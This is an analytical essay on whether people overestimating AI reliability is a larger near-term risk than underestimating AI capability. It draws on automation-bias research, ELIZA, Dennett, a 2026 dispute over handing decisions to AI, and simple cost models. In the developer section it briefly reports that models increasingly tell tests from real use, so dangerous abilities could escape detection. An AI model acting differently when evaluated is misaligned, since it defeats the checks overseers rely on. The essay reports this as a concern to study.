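# Is overestimating AI competence a larger near-term risk than underestimating AI capability?

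## What it means to overestimate or underestimate an AI system

People who use, buy, build or regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) system act on what they believe it can do. They overestimate the system when they believe it performs a task more reliably, or understands more, than it does. They underestimate it when they believe it can do less than it can, whether the ability is useful or dangerous. Researchers who studied autopilots and factory controllers encountered both errors decades ago, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

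The words "on the task at hand" matter because an AI system has no single level of competence. Its peak capability is the hardest thing it can do at its best, while its reliability is how often it gets an ordinary task right. In people the two tend to go together. A surgeon who can transplant a heart can presumably also read a thermometer. This pattern doesn't hold for AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by a large international group of experts, describes their capabilities as "jagged". Leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work.

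### One system, two errors

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The 1859 hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, volunteers ran it through several independent checkers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof as correct. Few people had expected this so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

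Less than three weeks before the announcement, NPR reported that millions of Americans were asking chatbots about the midterm elections and that the chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots, 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. For Claude, the figure was one in three. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

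Suppose a voter sees Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) and concludes that the program can surely tell her when her polling place closes. She overestimates its reliability. Her brother, who got a wrong closing time from the same chatbot in October, underestimates its peak capability if he decides that it is a toy and dismisses the idea that it could help with serious mathematics or serious crime. One person can hold both beliefs in the same week. The name "Claude" also covers several models, so the one that answers the voter's question may not be the one behind the famous result. The gap between peak capability and reliability may not close by itself. Williams raises the possibility of a world in which models solve the toughest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

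### Whose estimate is wrong

The consequences of a wrong estimate depend on who holds it, because different people decide different things on the strength of it.

| Holder of the estimate | What the holder decides | If the holder overestimates | If the holder underestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to act on an answer, and how much to check first | Acts on a wrong answer | Ignores a right answer and decides worse alone |
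| Deploying organisation, such as a hospital or a bank | Which tasks to hand over, and how many people to keep on checking | Puts the system to work too early | Goes without a better or cheaper service |
| Developer | Which tests to run, and which safeguards to build before release | Offers the system for work it cannot do | Releases a dangerous ability without safeguards |
| Government | What to permit, what to require and what to prepare for | Plans around abilities that do not exist | Leaves the public exposed to a danger it could have prepared for |

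*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of overestimation by users, in which lawyers submitted a court brief without knowing that six of its citations were to cases an AI model had made up. Its example for organisations is a hospital system that adopts AI diagnostics without adequate procedures for verifying them. This is premature deployment, which means using a system for a task before there is evidence that it does the task well enough. A public agency that answers citizens' questions with a chatbot also counts as an organisation here, because it is deploying the system rather than regulating it.

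Developers face a harder measurement problem, because a model may do less in a test than it can in real use. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability, and they underestimate the model if they do this poorly. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. When they added the safeguards, those companies had not established that the danger was real, and they chose to risk overestimating it.

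According to the same report, governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm.

The four estimates influence one another. A developer's advertising shapes what a hospital believes, and the hospital's choice shapes what its doctors believe. Ibrahim and colleagues note that organisations which treat an AI system as authoritative foster overreliance by signalling to staff that oversight is unnecessary or impossible. The estimates can also err in opposite directions at once. For example, users may trust a chatbot's everyday answers too much while ministers underestimate what the underlying model could do in expert hands. The claim that "people overestimate AI" is therefore vague unless it specifies which people.

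### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley divided human use of automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. In AI policy, however, "misuse" usually means malicious use, such as fraud or making weapons, whereas the operators in the 1997 paper mean no harm. The terms "overreliance" and "underreliance" avoid this confusion. Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means not following it when it is right and one's own judgement is worse.

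Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives cases of people overestimating and underestimating automation. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, however, rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

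Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which become more common when designers overlook how rarely the event they want to detect occurs. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 hours of operation, and an alarm sounds in 99% of the hours with a fault and 5% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, there will be 99 true alarms for 100 faults, and 4,995 false alarms in the 99,900 hours without a fault. Only about 2% of the alarms are real. An operator who stops responding is right that most alarms are false, but will miss almost every fault. The same arithmetic applies to AI software that screens scans or bank transfers for something rare.

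Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to describe designers automating a function, and managers introducing it, without due regard for how it affects human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. Unlike premature deployment, it can occur even when the machine does its own task well.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it and using one's own judgement. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a programmer accepts AI-written code with a security hole that she has the expertise to spot. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing on the scan. Errors of omission are harder to count because, while the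 bad code remains on file, nobody may ever connect the missed tumour with the software's failure to mark it.

One well-known psychological form of underreliance is algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better, often after seeing the algorithm err. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may underrely because they overrate their own abilities, cannot interpret the system, or already felt uneasy about automation.

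### Trust and reliance

A wrong estimate is a belief, while misuse and disuse are behaviours. Lee and See describe the steps between them using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system lead to an attitude towards it, which leads to an intention, which leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Lee and See treat reliance as a behaviour and define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

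How much people rely on a system may not match how competent they think it is. An operator may trust an automated system but not use it because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A junior lawyer who doubts a chatbot's citations may still paste them in when she has an hour left before a deadline, so she overrelies on the chatbot without overestimating it. People may also be mistaken about something other than the machine. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging the value of either the automated or the manual option among the causes of both misuse and disuse. A driver who overrates his own driving may switch off a good assistance system even if he judges that system correctly. A study that records only what people did with advice therefore does not show what they believed about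 its source.

Lee and See describe three ways trust can match or fail to match a system. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the system's actual capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and may lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If someone trusts a poor system about as much as an excellent one, their trust has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time or to the system as a whole.

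The trust of the voter in the earlier example lacks specificity. Even if her trust in Claude matched its average performance over all tasks, she would still trust it too much about polling hours and too little about number theory. An accurate estimate can also become outdated. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could reliably complete some programming work that takes a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A manager who judged these agents correctly in early 2025 and kept the same opinion would have been underestimating them a year later.

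### ELIZA

Unlike autopilots, programs that converse can tempt people to credit them with understanding. The first well-known case is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines and did not set out to invent the chatbot.

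*ELIZA*, Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on the program, explains the whole procedure. The program scans a typed sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one, and tries templates that split the sentence around it. It then inserts one of the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", a template that looks for "you" and "me" isolates "hate", and the program replies "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark such as "Please go on", or returns to something the user typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

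Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, a role he chose because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing of the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. ELIZA's users likewise supplied the knowledge and insight they found in the program. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and that the program showed how easy it is to create and maintain an "illusion of understanding". He added that people who make important decisions from computer output also constantly have to judge its credibility.

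IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* takes its title from the users' reaction, and Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, writes that people have known of this human tendency since ELIZA. But the case is weak evidence, because the 1966 paper does not report how many subjects were fooled and leaves the design of a rigorous experiment as an open question.

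Weizenbaum opens the paper by describing the opposite change of opinion. Once someone explains a program in plain language, he wrote, its magic crumbles, and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. The lower opinion was correct for ELIZA, which was little more than its rules. The same habit misleads people about current systems. Some dismiss a language model when they learn that it produces text by predicting one word after another, but they can't infer from this how much it can do.

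### Near-term risk and how to measure it

"Near term" means about the next five years, to around 2030 or 2031. Forecasts diverge even over so short a period: Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. An error with many possible consequences carries the sum of those products:

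R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where each p is the probability of one consequence and each s its severity. Only the harm that the error adds should count, over and above what would have happened had the holder judged the system correctly. Lost benefits belong in the sum, or else half of the case against underestimation drops out of it.

A tail risk, which is a small probability of very large harm, makes it hard to compare the two errors by their past losses. Suppose, for illustration, that overestimation causes ten million mistakes a year at $100 each, and that underestimation leaves a one in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Both errors then have an expected cost of $1 billion a year. After five years, the mistakes will have cost $5 billion, but there is about a 99.5% chance that the catastrophe will not have happened. If its yearly chance were one in 100, underestimation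 would be ten times as large a risk as overestimation, and there would still be about a 95% chance of five years without a catastrophe.

No one kind of evidence can settle the question. Controlled experiments in which the experimenter knows whether the advice is right can show how often people follow wrong advice or reject right advice, but the stakes are usually low. Comparing people's predictions with what systems then did measures the estimates themselves, which experiments on reliance do not. Incident records show harm that has occurred, but mostly harm that people notice and report. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and counted an entry as overreliance only if all three agreed. They found that such cases had increased as use of AI spread and had made up a sustained share of the total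 over a decade. A patient whose doctor ignored a correct AI diagnosis is much less likely to appear in such a collection.

Unprecedented catastrophes have no track record, so researchers have to rely on theoretical arguments about how they could happen and surveys of experts on how likely they are. Trials of remedies can test whether people can correct overestimation without worsening underestimation, or the reverse. For example, a warning that leads users to reject more wrong answers may also lead them to reject more right ones, so a trial has to count both.

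## The arguments on each side, and a way to compare them

In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, the philosopher Daniel Dennett likened the Singularity, the imagined moment when AI surpasses its creators in intelligence and takes over the world, to an urban legend. He wrote that alarm about it distracts people from a much closer disaster that needs no further breakthroughs, in which they hand control of their affairs to "artificial agents that can't think".

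### Dennett's argument

Dennett starts by noting that engineers had made their recent progress in AI largely by giving up on imitating human thought and using powerful computers to extract patterns from data. Lay people, he says, still imagine that any machine capable of an impressive feat must contain an agent much like a human being. They credit a useful tool with understanding, ask it to do more than its designers intended, and trust the results when they shouldn't.

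He then explains that people keep delegating because each step makes sense on its own. A calculator is faster than pencil and paper and almost perfectly reliable, a phone holds the train timetable, and a satellite navigator tracks a driver's position better than the driver does. Because people adopt these conveniences one at a time, they never have to decide whether to put civilisation on autopilot.

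People also get worse at skills they stop using, such as map reading, and the more they depend on a tool, the more helpless they are when it fails. Dennett thought people already depended so heavily on the internet that the panic after a crash could destroy society within days. He concluded that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

Only part of this argument concerns overestimation. A driver who knows exactly how good her navigator is will still forget the streets, so reliance erodes skill even when the belief behind it is accurate. The claim about understanding does concern overestimation, but Dennett concedes a lot on this point. He writes that if Watson, IBM's question-answering system, turned out to be better than human experts at diagnosis, it would be "morally obligatory" to use its results, and a doctor who defied it would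 be asking for a malpractice suit, whether or not Watson could think. He expects the same choice in other fields, and imagines handmade law and even handmade science becoming crafts like artisanal pottery.

So understanding stops mattering to the argument wherever someone has shown that the machine is more reliable. The argument then depends on the gap between the authority people give a machine and the competence it has. Better machines narrow that gap only if people don't give them more authority just as fast, and people have done so very fast. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026.

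### The 2026 dispute over ceding decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how far this should go. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far surpass human intelligence. On this view, once AI has proved better than anyone at work such as curing diseases or averting disasters, people would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, to insist on staying in control. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. If statistics show that the cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, they argue, people should do much less of the driving. The argument extends Dennett's concession about Watson from the clinic to much of public life.

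Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then denied supporting a handover. He also called handing governance to AI a "terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He distinguished governing a society from completing a task, and described his view on handing tasks to AI as "mixed". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) gives his examples of such tasks, which are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from end to end. He thinks giving AI more agency in such work is often desirable and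 will save many lives. He would also accept limits on how autonomously AI builds the next AI, and a slower rollout where people need time to adapt to job losses.

Observers disagree about how far to trust this denial. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but doubts that any company has a plan that avoids handover. He knows of only one stable alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not building superintelligent AI. He also points out that AI has already taken over some decisions, including those in the code it is writing on his computer as he types.

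Unlike Dennett, nobody in this dispute relies on the machines being clueless. Amodei's objection to AI government is about legitimacy. He compares it to the old argument over autocracy, in which a ruler's efficiency doesn't justify taking away people's right to govern themselves. That objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, so it is a reason to keep humans in charge but not evidence that people overestimate AI.

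Overestimation becomes a risk again when somebody has to check that the machine deserves the authority. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that the essayist Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the aims they wanted. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that an AI was fully aligned. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, writes that the AI already in use is powerful enough to transform the economy and politics, but the methods for aligning AI with the people it serves don't always work. Someone who gives power to a brilliant system with the wrong aims has judged its intelligence correctly but overestimated its reliability.

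Dennett's concession depends on a comparison that people can make only for some decisions. A hospital can check a program's diagnoses against what surgeons later find, but there is no similar check for decisions about how to divide a country's wealth or when to go to war. The argument from proven reliability is therefore strong for diagnosis and driving but weak for government, where a claim that the machine decides better is partly a claim about what people ought to want.

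The premise about decaying skills has grown stronger as machines have improved, because people get less practice at anything a machine does well. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five, ten or twenty years no human will have any idea what is happening in finance, politics or science. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that autonomous systems could make decisions people "no longer understand or control". Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to get reports on how much AI companies have automated their own development work. Such reports would address Dennett's point that each step looks harmless, because they would record what the steps add up to.

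Bishop, a computer scientist, argues that computers will never replicate all human cognitive faculties but may still threaten humanity's existence. If he is right, overestimating AI competence carries a tail risk too. For instance, a government might connect a program to its nuclear forces because it overrates how well the program can assess a crisis.

### The case from dismissed capability

The opposite worry, that people underestimate AI, dates back to at least 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published that year, the mathematician Alan Turing answered several objections to the idea that machines could think. He called one of them the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing didn't think this needed refuting, and suggested consolation instead. Mowshowitz still uses the phrase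 in *AI #162*, as a heading for news of people in "extremely deep denial" about AI. Their mistake is to judge a conclusion less likely because it is unpleasant.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained in a 2017 essay why such people might never get a clear signal to change their minds. The essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with an experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Most people who were alone reported it, but most of those sitting with others who stayed calm did not. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm not only informs people of a fire but also makes it socially safe for them to leave. He expected no equivalent for AI, so people waiting for everyone to agree would still be waiting when it was too late. He also gave cases in which even inventors failed to foresee their own inventions.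 Wilbur Wright, for example, told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

The case for preparing for powerful AI doesn't require predicting that it will arrive soon. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, made this point in 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected AI that could do most human jobs to arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect. They still wanted safety work to start at once because they thought it would take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change.

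According to this argument, underestimating AI capability leaves less time to prepare. If a safeguard takes ten years to develop, and officials expect a dangerous ability in 25 years, they can reasonably plan to start in year 15. If the ability arrives in year 12, they won't have started, although they could have been ready by starting in year 2. This can happen even if officials always expected the ability, as long as it arrives earlier than their plan allows for.

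Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, a policy commentary from July 2025, reasons this way, from a low estimate of AI capability to the view that there is little hurry. It took the danger seriously in principle, but argued that policymakers should spend most of their limited time and money on more urgent harms. It found "not a shred of evidence" that "today's glitchy AI agents" were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was "still plenty of time" to make advanced AI safe. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and, according to the company, speeding up the development of its next model. Writing code is only part of research, and the commentary may have judged the agents of mid-2025 fairly. But it was wrong to infer from their abilities how much time was left.

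Computer security shows the same problem over weeks instead of decades. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI policy, describes how AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure that autumn. Finding a flaw helps an attacker as much as someone trying to repair it, so the disclosures were part of an urgent effort to repair software before attackers could break in. A software company that didn't believe AI could find such flaws would have had no reason to hurry. It can still repair its program after an attack, but it can't recover secrets that the attackers have already copied.

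Ball expects more abilities of this kind, each with its own race between defenders and attackers. He told an audience at Harvard that much of the governance of advanced AI "will be built in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Laws made in a crisis may be too weak because they come late, or too broad because lawmakers are frightened, and both problems would result from not having looked ahead.

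How much society needs to adapt to AI depends on what one expects from it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, divides opinion into two schools. One expects AI to be as big as the industrial revolution or the internet, but not yet to replace everything people do. The other believes that AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and that even without a takeover, AI will very soon create security, political and biological dangers that society needs much more time to adapt to. Buterin thinks anyone with more than medium confidence about where AI is going is "totally crazy". But even the first school expects changes large enough to justify a great deal of preparation.

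Many people inside AI companies now ask outsiders to slow them down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each called in writing for regulation of the most advanced AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who grasps how serious the stakes are.

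These insiders have a stake in the question. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders promote the idea that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, call it a scandal that the Singularity, a dream from 1990s science fiction, still shapes debate. Teslo replies that the insiders' belief is sincere, not "marketing hype", and that the rest of society was far too quick to dismiss it. She also concedes that working close to a technology doesn't make people much better at predicting its effects. Ball himself thinks that believers in a coming handover have overestimated how quickly AI would displace people. Insiders are therefore more credible about their models' capabilities than about the models' effects on the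 world.

### A model of a single decision

The two arguments concern different mistakes, but in both somebody acts on a wrong estimate. A simple model makes the costs comparable. A person has to answer a question, and can either follow an AI system or use her own judgement. Four quantities matter:

- a is the AI's true accuracy, the share of such questions it gets right.
- b is the accuracy she believes it has.
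- h is her own accuracy.
- c is the cost of one wrong answer.

She follows the AI if b is greater than h. Following it has an expected cost of (1 − a)c, because it is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases, and relying on herself has an expected cost of (1 − h)c. The loss from misjudging the AI, L, is the difference between the option she chose and the better one:

L = (h − a)c, if b > h and h > a

L = (a − h)c, if b < h and h < a

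L = 0 otherwise

For example, a bookkeeper sorts 1,000 invoices, and each mistake costs $100 (c = $100). She gets 80% right alone (h = 0.80). The AI gets 70% right, but she believes it gets 90% right (a = 0.70, b = 0.90), so she follows it and makes 300 mistakes instead of 200. The extra mistakes cost 0.10c per invoice, or $10,000 in all.

Suppose instead that she has a better AI, which gets 92% right, but she believes it gets only 75% right (a = 0.92, b = 0.75). She therefore sorts the invoices herself and makes 200 mistakes, when the AI would have made 80. The loss is 0.12c per invoice, or $12,000. Her estimate was off by 17 percentage points, compared with 20 before, yet the smaller misjudgement cost her more. The loss depends on the difference between her actual accuracy and the AI's, and the size of her misjudgement matters only if it changes her decision about whether to use the AI.

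Many wrong estimates therefore do no harm. If the bookkeeper believes that the 92% system gets 99% right, she overestimates it but is still right to follow it. If she believes that a 60% system gets 70% right, she overestimates that one too but is still right to ignore it. An experiment or survey that finds people overestimating AI is weak evidence of harm unless someone also measures how well those people do alone.

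The table keeps her own accuracy at 0.80 and varies the AI's.

| AI's true accuracy | Loss per decision if she wrongly follows it | Loss per decision if she wrongly ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20c | None |
| 0.70 | 0.10c | None |
| 0.80 | None | None |
| 0.90 | None | 0.10c |
| 0.98 | None | 0.18c |

As the AI improves, the loss from wrongly following it shrinks, then disappears once the AI is as accurate as the person. After that, only underestimation can cause a loss. A belief that was harmless can therefore become harmful if it stays the same while the AI improves. Someone who believed a system was 75% accurate when it was 70% accurate overestimated it slightly and lost nothing. If she still believes 75% when its accuracy reaches 92%, she loses 0.12c on every decision.

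That is the best argument that underestimation is coming to account for a larger share of everyday losses, but it has limits. Ignoring the AI can cost this bookkeeper at most 0.20c per decision, because even a perfect system can only prevent the mistakes she would have made. Following a bad system can cost her up to 0.80c. This gap grows with the person's skill, so a surgeon who is right 99% of the time can gain little from a better system but lose a lot by following a bad one.

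People also use one system for many tasks, and its accuracy varies between them. Suppose the AI is 92% accurate on 90 tasks and 50% accurate on 10 harder ones, while the person is 80% accurate on all of them. Compared with someone who follows the AI only where it is better, someone who always follows it makes 3 more mistakes on average (10 × 0.30), and someone who never follows it makes 10.8 more (90 × 0.12). Never following the AI leads to more mistakes than always following it until the harder tasks make up about 29% of the total. But as systems improve, people give them harder work, which raises that share again. This is Dennett's worry in terms of the model: authority can grow as fast as competence, so there are always some tasks on which a is below h.

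### Safeguards against rare disasters

A developer deciding whether to build a safeguard has to estimate the probability of a disaster, usually without repeated decisions to learn from. Suppose the safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent 80% of the $1 billion loss from a disaster, or $800 million. If the developer puts the probability of the disaster at 0.1%, the expected benefit is 0.001 × $800 million, or $0.8 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer doesn't build it.

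If the true probability is 2%, the expected benefit is $16 million, so the decision costs society $15 million after subtracting the $1 million price. A developer who makes the opposite mistake, believing 2% when the truth is 0.1%, pays $1 million for a benefit of $0.8 million and wastes $0.2 million. Underestimation costs 75 times as much in this example, and that difference is the basis for the view that it is better to be safe.

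The ratio depends heavily on the safeguard's price, however. At $10 million, overestimation is the more expensive error, because the developer who wrongly believes 2% wastes $9.2 million, while the one who wrongly believes 0.1% forgoes only $6 million. The size of a possible catastrophe therefore can't justify a particular measure unless we also know what the measure costs. Tests before release may resemble the $1 million safeguard, while a ban on publishing models that others could freely use might cost far more.

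A missing safeguard doesn't prove that anyone underestimated the danger, either. Suppose the developer would pay for only 5% of the damage and strangers would bear the rest. Even if the developer correctly estimates the probability at 2%, the $1 million safeguard is worth only $0.8 million to the company, so it will leave the safeguard out.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the probabilities themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deducing it from a trusted theory, or by showing a good record of judgement. Insurers can base their estimates on thousands of past car accidents, and astronomers can work out how often a large asteroid should hit from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Forecasters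 estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction have no similar past events or comparable theory to use.

A forecaster's record doesn't help much here, as a thought experiment shows. One forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates every danger less likely than that, sometimes enormously. Yet if the two forecast different sets of events and are graded by the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Another common measure, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Unsure forecasters therefore have a reason to give a probability from the top of their range.

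This objection is a serious problem for the safeguard calculation. The $1 million safeguard is worth building only if the probability is above 0.125%, so the decision depends on whether it is 0.1% or 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting tournament in which high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from skilled forecasters. Those estimates were of extinction by 2100, a much more extreme event, but nobody has shown that people forecasting AI risks can tell 0.1% from 0.2% for lesser disasters.

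The uncertainty doesn't favour doing nothing, though. The developer's 0.1% has no better foundation than the critic's 2%, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late. They object mainly to governments relying on such forecasts, because governments have to justify restrictions to the people they burden, but they accept that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A developer considering a cheap test of its own product can therefore act on a rough guess, whereas a ministry that wants to restrict everybody needs a better-founded estimate.

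### What the model leaves out

The model adds up mistakes as if they were independent. Different doctors often get different patients wrong, but a thousand hospitals using the same AI may all get the same type of patient wrong at once. In an extreme case, 1,000 hospitals face one question about a new disease. If each relies on its own doctors, who are right 80% of the time and err independently, about 200 hospitals will get it wrong. If all of them follow one system that is 92% accurate, there is a 92% chance that none will get it wrong and an 8% chance that all will. The expected number of errors falls from 200 to 80, as the model predicts. But the more accurate option could still be more dangerous, because a health service might cope with 200 failures and collapse under 1,000.

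It also assumes that people can see mistakes, so it takes b as given and does not explain where it comes from. A manager who discovers only half of an AI's errors will see a system with 70% accuracy as 85% accurate. If her staff are right 80% of the time, she will put the system in charge, even though she has kept her records honestly. Underestimation can also go unnoticed. Someone who stops consulting an AI after a bad experience never finds out how often it would have been right since, so nothing in her daily work corrects her estimate.

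Some kinds of mistake also do more harm than others. A program that screens for cancer can send a healthy person for an unnecessary biopsy or send a sick one home, and using a single value for c counts these as equally harmful. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, if each mistake on the ten hard tasks does ten times as much harm, the total harm from always following the AI rises from 3c to 30c. The total from never following it is still 10.8c, so always following it is now the worse policy, even though the AI's performance hasn't changed.

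In the model, Dennett's point about skills corresponds to a fall in h. If the bookkeeper relies on the 70% system for years and her own accuracy drops from 80% to 65%, the model records no loss, because following the AI has become the right choice. Yet the business's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%, and it has no one left who can do better. To count that damage, one has to compare the result with the skill she would have kept had she not relied on the AI.

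Finally, looking at a single decision leaves out what real users can learn from small failures. A shop that trusts a chatbot with refunds will soon see the complaints and can withdraw it. People tend to correct their beliefs when the resulting errors are frequent, visible and minor, as they are in many everyday cases of overestimation. The first successful attack on a power grid or release of a virus may come without smaller failures to learn from, which is Yudkowsky's argument about the missing alarm. But people can also fail to learn in ordinary use, if the errors are hard to see or the staff who could have caught them have already been dismissed.

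## Experiments on following wrong AI advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have given people deliberately wrong computer advice to measure how often they follow it. Nearly all of this work concerns users rather than organisations, developers or governments.

### Simulated flights

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with a computer aid to students who flew it without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full procedure. Each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge went into the red, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 of these events over eight flights. For half of the students, a program announced the events and told them what to do,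 but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers had told these students that the program could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

The students with the program missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 3% of them. The students with the program also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have revealed the errors. They still got more events right overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84, because the program was usually right.

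Professional pilots made similar mistakes, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they knew of five other indicators they could check. Afterwards, they said the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

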